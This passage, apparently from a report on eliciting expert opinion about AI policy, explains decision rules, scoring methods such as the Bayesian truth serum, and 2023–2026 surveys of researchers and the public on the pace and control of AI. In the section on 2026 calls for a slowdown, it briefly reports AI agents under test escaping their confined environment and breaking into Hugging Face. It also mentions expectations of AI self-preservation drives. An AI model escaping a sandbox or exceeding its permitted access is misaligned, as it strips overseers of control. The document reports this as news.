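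They can also judge by regret, which is the difference between a strategy's rating in a scenario and the best rating that any strategy gets there. If AI progress is rapid, rapid development is rated 2 and the best strategy is rated 8, so the regret is 6. The largest regret in any scenario is 6 for rapid development, 4 for open competition and 3 for shared decision-making, so shared decision-making comes first again. Stewart and colleagues cite electricity system planners who have used a regret rule to compare strategies across scenarios.

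Both rules have awkward consequences. Under the worst-case rule, rapid development would come last even if the chance of rapid progress were one in a million. Whoever writes the scenarios therefore has a lot of power, because one far-fetched disaster can move a strategy to the bottom of the ranking.

Under the regret rule, adding a strategy to the list can change how the others rank, even if the new strategy comes last. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth strategy, abolishing all AI regulation, and the experts rate it 10 with slow progress but 1 with moderate or rapid progress. Its largest regret is 7, the highest of the four, so it comes last. But it also raises the best rating for slow progress from 8 to 10, which raises the largest regret of shared decision-making from 3 to 5. The largest regret of open competition is still 4, so open competition now comes first.

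Analysts often say they want a "robust" strategy, but Stewart and colleagues warn against judging robustness only by how little the results vary. For example, a strategy that experts rate 3 in every scenario is consistent but not very good. In *Combining scenario planning and multi-criteria decision analysis in practice* (2006), Montibeller, Gummer and Tumidei score the strategies within each scenario and look for ones that perform reasonably well across the scenarios, without calculating an overall total.

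### When probabilities can serve as weights

Probabilities make sense as weights only if the scenarios cover every possibility and do not overlap. The economists had to divide 100 per cent among slow, moderate and rapid progress, so their figures meet this condition at least roughly. Probabilities assigned to the Centre for Future Generations' ten endings would not, because the endings leave out many possible futures.

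The choice of strategy must also not change the probabilities. Stewart and colleagues insist that scenarios describe outside forces, kept separate from the strategies under comparison. This is a serious problem for the AI example, since a government that adopts rapid development presumably hopes to make rapid progress more likely. If the strategy moved 10 percentage points from slow to rapid progress, its score would be

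0.286 × 8 + 0.474 × 6 + 0.240 × 2 = 5.61,

and it would fall from first place to last. An analyst can use different probabilities for each strategy, but then needs experts to forecast how each one would affect the pace of AI.

The ratings also have to reflect how experts feel about risk. In a weighted sum, an even chance of an 8 or a 2 is worth the same as a certain 5. An expert might accept that if the 2 stands for a disappointing decade. But if it stands for permanently losing control of AI, most people would take the certain 5, so the 2 should have been a much lower number. Decision theorists call ratings that reflect these preferences about risk "utilities", and their weighted sum is the strategy's expected utility.

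Finally, analysts should combine each expert's ratings with that expert's own probabilities, or probabilities the expert accepts, before averaging across the group. Suppose the experts who most dislike rapid development in a world of rapid progress also think such a world most likely. Multiplying the group's average rating by its average probability would then make rapid development look better than it does to the experts.

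### Why an expert might exaggerate

These calculations assume that experts report what they really want, but an expert can sometimes get a better result by answering strategically. In the example with 100 experts, shared decision-making has the highest mean rating, 7.00. The 25 experts who favour open competition could rate it 10 and both other strategies 0. Open competition would then lead with a mean of 7.00, while shared decision-making would drop to 5.50.

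Counting first choices gives the same 25 experts a different reason to misreport their preferences. Rapid development, their last choice, wins that count. If they named their second choice, shared decision-making, as their first, shared decision-making would win by 60 to 40.

Respondents can manipulate even head-to-head choices. The 35 supporters of shared decision-making could pretend to prefer rapid development to open competition, which would produce the circular result described earlier, and open competition would no longer win. If the researcher then used mean ratings instead, shared decision-making would win.

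A better counting rule would not solve the problem of strategic misreporting. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings of three or more options, and every option can win, then either one person decides the result or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

One person among several hundred can hardly change a survey's result, so they have little reason to answer strategically. In a panel of 19, the size of the European study's second round, each member accounts for more than 5 per cent of the answers. Campaigners and company staff also know that journalists and politicians read such surveys. If the survey is anonymous, nobody can hold an expert to account for an exaggerated answer. Researchers can at least check whether different counting rules change the order of the strategies, as they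 do in this example.

### Paying for honest forecasts

For forecasts, researchers can make honesty pay. The best-known method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that an expert privately thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Congress will pass an AI licensing law. If the expert reports 70 per cent, the expected score is

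0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

If the expert wants to make the law seem inevitable and reports 100 per cent, the expected score worsens to 0.30. Reporting 90 or 50 per cent gives 0.25. The honest report of 70 per cent has the best expected score, and a scoring rule with this property is called proper.

Proper scoring rules are less reliable with real people, some of whom mind losing money more than they enjoy winning the same amount. *Lossed in translation* describes an experiment with 183 students at the University of Amsterdam in which an adjusted quadratic rule recovered relatively accurate beliefs from such people.

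Preferences cannot be scored against outcomes, because no event can prove them true or false. If an expert says "I would prefer shared decision-making" and a government tries it with terrible results, the expert may regret the preference but did not lie about it. Paying experts whenever their preferred policy became law would only encourage them to name policies that were likely to pass. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, point out that to grade such answers directly, a researcher would already have to know everyone's true opinion, which would make the survey unnecessary.

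### Predicting other people's answers

When there is no outcome to score a forecast against, researchers can ask for a metaprediction, a forecast of what other respondents will answer, and score it against the survey's results. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a question of this kind about AI progress, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends such questions for subjects where researchers cannot check the answers or would have to wait too long to do so, including long-range scenarios and the effects of policies meant to reduce risk.

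Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into a payment method in *Reciprocal Scoring*. They divide forecasters with good records into two separate teams and ask each forecaster to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize is larger when the squared distance between the prediction and that median is smaller. If forecasters expect the other team to research the question carefully, their best guess at its median is their own best estimate of the truth.

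Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all do serious modelling and answer 500 million, all do a quick internet search and answer 100 million, or all do nothing and answer zero. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing alone. The two low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one of the three always works hard, that the prize is worth the effort, and that people who work hard will reach the same answer.

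Forecasters may also leave out something they know if they expect the other team to have missed it. To reduce this problem, Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 per cent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent.

In a randomised experiment, forecasters paid in this way were as accurate as forecasters paid under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with no reward for accuracy. The researchers then had superforecasters estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 and ranked the policies by those estimates. AI researchers could rank proposed policies by predicted effect in the same way.

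The method does not reveal what the forecasters themselves want. An expert who wants a pause in AI development but knows few colleagues agree can correctly predict low support and collect the full prize. Paying people to give the same answer as the majority would be worse, because those who suspected they were in the minority would have a reason to hide their views.

### The Bayesian truth serum

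Drazen Prelec, a management professor at MIT, published a method in 2004 that is supposed to reward honesty even about opinions. In a Bayesian truth serum survey, each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what percentage of respondents will choose each answer. Researchers then give high scores to answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the respondents collectively predicted. The score for an answer, called its information score, is

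log (actual share of respondents / geometric mean of the predicted shares).

In an invented example, 100 experts answer the question "Should companies develop AI more slowly?" Forty say yes, and each of them predicts that 35 per cent of the experts will say yes. Sixty say no, and each of them predicts 20 per cent. The geometric mean of the predictions is 25.0 per cent for yes and 73.6 per cent for no. (These need not add up to 100.) With natural logarithms, the scores are

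yes: log (40 / 25.0) = +0.47

no: log (60 / 73.6) = −0.20.

"Yes" scores higher even though it is the minority answer. Respondents also receive a score for their predictions, which is zero if the prediction is perfect and negative otherwise. Supporters of slower development each receive −0.01 for their predictions, and opponents receive −0.10. If the answer and prediction scores count equally, each supporter has a total of +0.46 and each opponent −0.31, and the 40 supporters together gain what the 60 opponents lose.

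The opponents would have scored better by lying, but they could not have known that. An opponent believes that 80 per cent of experts will say no and expects supporters to predict a lower figure. Those lower predictions would pull the group's average prediction below 80 per cent, so the opponent expects "no" to be surprisingly common. A supporter can reason the same way about "yes". Weaver and Prelec compare this to an exam in which two students reach different answers. At least one must be wrong, but each does best by writing down the answer they believe.

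This reasoning works only if people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think and expect others to be honest. Prelec's proof also assumes that respondents would all make the same predictions if they set their own opinions aside, that they adjust those predictions correctly in light of their opinions, and that there are too many respondents for any one to affect the percentages. Weaver and Prelec doubt that any real survey meets all these conditions.

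Small expert panels could be a particular problem. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) cites a case with three respondents in which honesty is not the best strategy. It also notes that scores have no lower limit when someone predicts 0 or 100 per cent, so researchers have to restrict extreme predictions. Respondents could also coordinate on answers unrelated to their opinions. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes this weakness in peer prediction, a related method that pays people according to how well their answers predict someone else's. It notes that people can earn at least as much from uninformative answers as from honest ones.

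### The experimental record

Weaver and Prelec tested the serum by asking 133 people which names and terms they recognised from a list of 72, a third of which were fake. The control group claimed to recognise 20 per cent of the fakes, compared with 14 per cent among people who knew that the top third of serum scorers would each win $25. The share was 42 per cent when the researchers instead paid participants 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise, and 14 per cent when they offered both rewards.

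In a second experiment, the researchers based payments directly on the scores and showed participants the payment after each item. The results were similar, with claims to recognise fakes falling from 24 per cent in the control group to 13 per cent with the serum. A few fakes still fooled people, since the serum can reward them for saying what they believe but can't correct a sincere mistake. More than half of the serum group, for example, claimed to know the grammatical term "interjunction", probably because they were thinking of "interjection".

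In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) had almost 4,000 people toss coins in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have been about 50 per cent tails. The control group reported 43 per cent tails and the serum group 47 per cent, so the serum removed about half of the apparent cheating. In a similar experiment with dice, some people could see the scores for each possible answer, while others knew only that an algorithm was checking their honesty. Both groups were more honest than the control group, with no significant difference between them. Much of the effect may therefore come from people believing that their honesty is being checked, whatever formula is used.

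Later studies of opinions have been less encouraging. Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022), in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, repeated an experiment that had found a difference in answers to seven questions on subjects such as torture and moral responsibility. They found no significant difference between people paid under the serum and people paid only for taking part, though they could have missed a very small one. They also found weak evidence that predicting other people's answers changes one's own, even without a bonus.

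Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, asked 877 people whether they agreed with ten uncomfortable statements, such as that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. They expected the serum to make people admit more of these views, but participants under the serum agreed less. Their totals averaged about 23 on a scale from 10 to 50, compared with 25 in the control group. Paying part of the bonus halfway through, to build trust, made no difference. Neville and Williams suggest that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They also acknowledge that they may have misjudged which answers were embarrassing, in which case lower agreement could have been more honest.

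The serum worked most clearly in tasks where researchers knew the truth and often paid people to answer untruthfully. Weaver and Prelec also report that it removed a common bias in answers about contributing to a public good. But the two later studies used opinion scales much like those in surveys of AI experts, and neither found the expected benefit. None of these experiments involved AI experts, whose reasons for misreporting are more likely to be political than financial. A $25 prize would probably not persuade a campaigner to moderate a rating, or a company employee to admit to wanting strict regulation.

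The incentive to answer honestly is also weaker when experts follow the field closely. If they have all read that 40 per cent of their colleagues want slower development, they will all predict about 40 per cent, whatever they want themselves. No answer would then seem likely to be more common than predicted, and an honest expert could expect to score no higher than a dishonest one.

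## How fast experts want AI to be developed

The main surveys of how fast experts want AI to develop asked them directly, without using methods that reward honesty. In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the study whose forecasts for two similar-sounding kinds of full automation were 69 years apart. They invited researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five major AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 15 per cent took part.

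The researchers asked participants what rate of worldwide AI progress over the following five years "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally.

| Preferred rate of progress | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
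| Much slower | 4.8% |

Faster progress was preferred by 38.4 per cent and slower progress by 34.7 per cent, so the field was almost evenly divided. Grace and colleagues note that large changes of speed were less popular than small ones. This was truer of slowing down than of speeding up, since three times as many people chose "much faster" as "much slower". The survey had no option to stop, but anyone who wanted a halt would presumably have chosen "much slower", so very few can have wanted one.

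These answers are from 2023, so "current speed" meant the pace of a year in which OpenAI released GPT-4 and its competitors released their first chatbots. A researcher who was content with that pace could find the pace of 2026 much too fast without having changed their views.

The instruction about all projects removes the worry that a careful developer would fall behind a careless one, which is one of the most common reasons for opposing a slowdown. A researcher could answer "somewhat slower" and still vote against a law that slowed only American companies. The question therefore measures which pace people prefer but gives little evidence of which policies they would support.

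In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report that 70 per cent of respondents thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in 2016. Only about half of the sample received this question. If those respondents were typical, at least 35 per cent of researchers wanted more safety research but not slower progress, since only 34.7 per cent wanted slower progress.

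### Developing AI "as quickly as possible"

A larger survey followed in the summer of 2024. A University College London team invited almost 100,000 people to take part. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 4,260 people in at least 92 countries who had posted AI papers online. The team asked respondents whether they agreed that "AI should be developed as quickly as possible". Four in ten disagreed and 29 per cent agreed, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025).

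The four in ten who disagreed with the statement do not necessarily want slower AI. Someone who liked the pace of 2024 would also disagree, because "as quickly as possible" leaves no time for testing or anything else. The 29 per cent who agreed is harder to explain, because it is nearly twice the share that chose "much faster" in 2023, though some people may have taken "possible" to mean "safely possible".

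About half of the researchers (51 per cent) thought AGI was inevitable, and they were significantly more likely than the others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The survey can't show why. They may have thought a delay would only postpone AGI's benefits, but inevitability could equally be a reason to take time to prepare. They were also more likely to name existential risk or loss of control as their greatest worry (5 per cent, against 1 per cent of the others).

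When the team asked an open question about what worried people most, very few named pace itself. The speed of development accounted for 1.6 per cent of answers and progress stalling for 1 per cent. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent. A researcher who worries about fraud or unemployment may want slower AI for that reason, but the team didn't ask for remedies in this question.

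O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of events such as human extinction, as if they had special knowledge of the future. This criticism does not apply to the survey's question about pace, which did not require a probability estimate and allowed a wider range of answers than O'Donovan and colleagues' own question.

### When to build AGI

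People who want faster AI in general may not want AGI soon. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI professionals about AGI, defined as AI that is better at science, engineering and mathematics than the best human scientists. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Respondents could say that "we" should never build AGI, should build it eventually but not soon, should build it soon but not as fast as possible, or should develop more powerful and general systems as fast as possible.

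Most of the safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided, "with 36 preferring rapid development". The 36 is almost certainly a percentage, because industry supplied only 16.3 per cent of the respondents, which is fewer than 36 people. Field's figures for the four professional groups (66.3, 16.3, 9.3 and 8.1 per cent) match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, which suggests that about 25 of the 111 respondents did not state their profession. If 14 respondents worked in industry, five of them would be 36 per cent.

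Responses from five people are weak evidence of what the AI industry wants. The eight safety researchers are also a poor sample of their profession, since most of them came through the Cambridge fellowship programme in which Field carried out the study.

Across Field's whole sample, people's preferences about when to build AGI were linked to their beliefs about AI, which formed two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated, and tended to want AGI sooner. Others expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, such as self-preservation, and tended to want AGI later or never. On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wanted AGI soon gave an average of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8.

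Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research on AI safety. Respondents who knew the term "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek similar means, such as power) were less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, their opinions barely changed.

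The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, also asked about AGI in a survey answered by 475 people, two-thirds of them academics and about a fifth from corporate research (AAAI, 2025). O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77 per cent prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23 per cent prioritised pursuing AGI directly. Yet 70 per cent opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47 per cent (77 + 70 − 100) prioritised balancing risk and benefit but opposed a pause.

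About three-quarters of the respondents thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, so they had less reason to want an emergency stop. The question was also about pausing research, which professors may have seen as a threat to their own work. People who propose pausing the largest commercial models rarely mean to stop that work.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that AI agents under test had escaped their confined environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Later that month, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that they asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if necessary. Like the Off Switch that Barnett and Scher propose, such tools could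 appeal even to someone who was happy with the current pace but wanted a way to slow down later. The letter also records only those who signed, so we can't tell how many of their colleagues disagreed with it and how many never read it.

On September 6th, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward "at all costs" seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Two days later, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed the same day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct but said the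 details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies should keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had. Anthropic promised to give such evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems regardless of what its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This access does not itself slow development, though evaluators may well find reasons to slow down. It was the only part of Amodei's three-part plan that Anthropic committed to on its own.

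There is some reason to believe executives who say they want to go slower. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidential papers to sell shares to the public, and investors do not usually reward a company for promising less growth. Still, some people have long dismissed the executives' warnings as advertising for the power of their products. The simplest reading is that the executives want a slowdown if everyone else slows down too. Axios describes them as asking governments and rivals to impose a restraint that they can't safely adopt alone. This is close to the situation in the 2023 survey, where any change of speed affected all projects equally.

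CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks a joint slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. In Policy Delphi terms, the executives rated such a slowdown as desirable but left its feasibility open.

A small survey from the following month suggests that many researchers agreed with them. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models, another 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary pause, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. All other answers made up about a fifth, so at most that share wanted to go faster, compared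 with 38 per cent in 2023.

The two surveys are not directly comparable, although the change between them looks large. Cybernews asked about the most powerful models and included a pause among the answers, while Grace and colleagues asked about AI progress in general and offered no such option. Even if the 103 respondents had been a random sample, the 55 per cent who wanted to slow down or pause would carry a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. They also answered within weeks of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Opinion has probably moved towards caution since 2023, but these figures can't show by how much or whether the change will last.

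### What more time would achieve

Coxon favours delay because AI systems are improving very quickly and nobody yet knows how to control them safely, or whether anyone will find out in time, he told NPR in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, thinks current models pose little risk. But he puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

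Even a high risk justifies delay only if the extra time would reduce it, and Amodei thinks it now would. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he saw little sense in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently on their own or to carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. Current models give researchers real failures to study, and he believes one or two more years before AI reaches "critical levels" could substantially lower the risk if companies spend the time on safety.

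Amodei also gives two of the main reasons for speed. In his essay, quoted in AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. Researchers who favour speed often add that the danger is far off. In Field's survey, 42 per cent agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and in October 2026 just over half of Cybernews's respondents still thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

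An invented calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year through better medicine, so that a year's delay costs 5 million lives. About 8 billion people are alive. Counting only them, the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by

5 million / 8 billion ≈ 0.06 percentage points.

Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent, the lower end of Hubinger's estimate, should therefore accept the delay if it removes even a hundredth of that risk. If they put the risk at 0.1 per cent, the delay would have to remove more than 60 per cent of it to be worth accepting, which is a lot to expect from a one-year delay.

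The median respondent in the 2023 survey gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. At that level of risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed little more than 1 per cent of the risk. Yet only about a third of respondents preferred slower progress. Some may have expected far greater benefits from AI than this example assumes, or may not weigh a small chance of extinction against certain benefits in this way. But many probably doubted that slower progress would make AI safer. Safety researchers may learn little from an extra year if they need to study powerful models that the slowdown also delays. Amodei held roughly this position in 2023, and his later change of mind shows how much the value of a delay depends on its timing.

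Experts who accept that more time reduces the risk but still oppose a delay are usually worried about competition. If only some developers slow down, those who care least about safety could take the lead.

### How the public compares

Several polls from September 2026 covered public views on the pace of AI development. Data for Progress published its results three days before Amodei's essay, and the other pollsters surveyed people in the weeks after it.

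| Poll | People asked | Answer closer to delay | Answer closer to speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 American adults | AI is developing too fast: 64% | Too slow: 8% |
| Public First for Politico | Over 2,000 adults in each of six countries | Pause development: 45–51% | Continue: 31–40% |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely American voters | Support a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence: 68% | Oppose it: 25% |

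In the AP-NORC poll, 27 per cent thought the pace of AI development was about right. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that about three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears China would gain an advantage.

AP-NORC asked people to judge the present speed of AI development, but not how much slower they would like it to go or what anyone should do about it. A person who wants a few more months of testing therefore gives the same answer as one who wants a permanent ban. Public First, whose poll is described in Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, asked people to choose between pausing to reduce risks and continuing for the sake of major benefits. Given that choice, only about half of the public supported a pause.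 Data for Progress asked about a bill that combined a pause until a new federal regulator had set safety rules with a permanent ban on superintelligence, so voters who liked only one of these measures had to accept or reject both.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI down but very few wanted to stop it. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. Those wishes are compatible only if China also slows down or the United States has a large enough lead to give some of it up.

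These surveys don't establish whether the public and experts disagree about the pace of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was moving too fast. In the Cybernews survey, taken within two weeks of that poll, about 55 per cent of researchers wanted to slow down or pause. The 9-point difference could easily be due to chance, because the Cybernews survey included only 103 researchers, and the two surveys asked different questions. The 35 per cent of researchers who preferred slower progress in 2023 are a poorer comparison, because that figure is three years older than the AP-NORC one. To find out whether the two groups disagree, a pollster would have to ask both groups the 2023 question in the same month.

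## Competition, openness and a voice in decisions

An expert's preference for slowing AI down only if every rival does the same concerns who builds AI and who has the authority to make all of them comply, as well as the speed of development.

### Three ways to build advanced AI

Rivalry between companies, freely downloadable models and a single government project involve separate questions, though people often treat them as points on one line from open to closed. Rivalry is about how many organisations build the most capable systems, openness is about who may inspect and alter a system afterwards, and a single project is about who is in charge. For example, three companies can compete fiercely while keeping their models secret, and a government laboratory could publish everything it makes.

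The usual case for competition is that a country without it will fall behind. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) quotes an expert at an American nonprofit who wanted limited regulation "so that we can innovate and we can compete", but thought that having no guardrails at all would be "wild". Competition can also limit any one company's power, because customers and governments can turn to a rival. The main objection, which AI executives themselves raised in September 2026, is that a developer afraid of losing has a reason to hurry.

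Supporters of open models make a broader case. OpenUK (2023), which promotes open technology in Britain, lists "transparency, managing bias, enabling competition, and the opportunity for collaborative innovation" as benefits. Outsiders can download a model, examine it, adapt it to their own language and run it without asking permission. They also avoid the cost of training one. A researcher in University College London's survey complained that "only the rich and big organizations can afford the GPUs", the chips that developers use for training. But a developer can't recall a model once people have copied it, and anyone with a copy can try to remove its safeguards. Even with open models, whoever can afford the chips still decides what to train and whether to release it.

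The best argument for a single project is that it has no competitors. If its managers find a dangerous fault, they can stop for six months without losing customers, and in a democracy they answer to an elected government. But a national project removes only domestic competition. Another country may respond by starting its own project, creating a race between states. An international project would solve that problem if every capable country joined, but it would put a great deal of power in one place.

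Some experts want a combination. Supporters of d/acc, for instance, want many independent developers as well as technology that favours defence.

### What AI researchers want from industry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London, whose question about speed divided researchers, ran their survey between 20 June and 22 July 2024. Most respondents agreed that "the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research" and that "advanced AI models should be open-source".

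The team left "open-source" undefined because researchers dispute its meaning. Some only require that anyone can download the trained model. Others also expect the code and the training data, which are needed to rebuild the model or find out what went into it. The meaning of "advanced" also changes as models improve. A researcher who wanted companies to release the best models of 2024 may feel differently about models that can break into a well-defended network.

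Respondents could agree that industry has too big a role without agreeing on who should have a bigger one. Some may have meant governments, the public or smaller companies, but many probably had universities in mind, since 77 per cent worked in universities or research organisations. One wrote that their biggest worry was that the "leading edge of research is not in universities". A professor with that worry may want public money for computing power but not care how many large AI companies there are.

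Few researchers named corporate power as their greatest worry. The team's coders put 3.9 per cent of answers under concentration of power, 3.2 per cent under profit-driven development and 2.1 per cent under technology companies. Each answer could receive up to three codes, so the share who mentioned any of these is between 3.9 and 9.2 per cent. This is consistent with the majority view that industry is too influential, because people can want something changed without it being their greatest worry.

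Researchers also had firm views about responsibility. Two-thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. If more than half wanted open models and two-thirds wanted responsible creators, at least one in six wanted both:

50 + 67 − 100 = 17 per cent.

These two wishes can conflict. A company can watch for misuse and cut off customers when it sells access to a model, but not after it has published the model. If being "responsible" means paying for any harm strangers do with a model, few developers would publish one. A researcher who holds both views may only mean that developers should test a model properly before releasing it, but the question was too general to establish this.

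Support for a single project is harder to establish. About a third of AI experts and more than half of economists backed the "Manhattan Project for AI" in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, but that policy consisted of subsidies and easier permits, which companies could receive while keeping control of their own models. The Millennium Project's panel rated international agencies and ownerless AGI about equally, but it was rating effectiveness rather than preference. Researchers' support for a public project may depend on its purpose. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked them about research funding, they were keen on government money for AI in healthcare and education, and much less keen on money for military AI.

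### What foreign policy experts expect

In July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, published the largest recent survey on who will control advanced AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports the answers of more than 350 foreign policy specialists from around the world with knowledge of AI, security, governance, civil society or law. They placed the world of 2035 on two scales from 0 to 100. One ran from two or three to dozens of actors able to build frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day). The other ran from common rules that all major countries obey to a separate framework for each country. Together, the scales give four possible futures.

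| | Few can build frontier AI | Many can build frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Common rules | Regulated Bipolarity | Inclusive Governance |
| Fragmented rules | Contested Hegemony | Fragmented Multipolarity |

Brandt and Segal report in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that 46 per cent expected a few actors and 54 per cent expected dozens, with hardly anyone in between. More than 80 per cent expected fragmented rules, so fewer than 20 per cent expected either of the futures with common rules. Because every respondent had to answer both questions, at least 26 per cent (46 + 80 − 100) expected Contested Hegemony, which combines a few actors with fragmented rules, and at least 34 per cent expected Fragmented Multipolarity, which combines dozens of actors with fragmented rules.

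Brandt and Segal think the split over concentration comes from two theories of how AI improves. If progress keeps depending on bigger models, more data and more computing power, only a few organisations will be able to afford it. If someone finds cheaper methods or chips, many more can take part. This matters for preferences too, because an expert may want dozens of developers but think it pointless to ask for them while a single training run costs so much.

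The scale doesn't measure the choice between competition and central control. An "actor" could be a company or a state, and two or three actors could be bitter rivals. Even Regulated Bipolarity, the most orderly of the concentrated futures, has two sides.

Almost all the questions in CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, are about what experts expect to happen. The next table lists some of the results alongside what the experts actually judged.

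| Result | What experts judged | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 70% think AI labs will be the most powerful non-state actors | Which kind of non-state actor AI will probably strengthen most by 2035 | Forecast |
| 5% expect domestic institutions to keep up with AI | How well regulators, courts and civic bodies will have kept pace by 2035 | Forecast |
| A US–China agreement is the likeliest source of binding rules | Who is most likely to have driven a binding framework, if one emerges | Conditional forecast |
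| Over 70% see a serious accident as the likeliest trigger for change | How far each of seven events would shift their estimates, if it happened within three years | Conditional forecast |

Brandt and Segal's summary makes the last result sound stronger than the question supports. CFR asked experts how much an accident would change their estimates, but not how likely one was. It asked the same about six other events, including a treaty, the nationalisation of a leading lab and an open-source release as capable as the best closed models. An expert could say that nationalisation would greatly change their estimates while believing it will never happen.

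Some of the results that read like wishes or fears come from questions about what was likely. Brandt and Segal say that respondents named regulatory capture, in which AI companies gain power over the bodies meant to oversee them, among their top concerns, along with job disruption and democratic backsliding. CFR had asked where slow institutions were most likely to cause instability and named only four possible answers, three of which became these "top concerns". Brandt and Segal also report that 64 per cent think poorer countries can benefit meaningfully only if developers fundamentally change how they build AI, towards systems that need less data, energy and computing power. The nearest question asked which of four routes to development was most likely for poorer countries, so respondents could choose one without thinking it was the only one. The closest answer was that AI becomes cheap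 and widely available.

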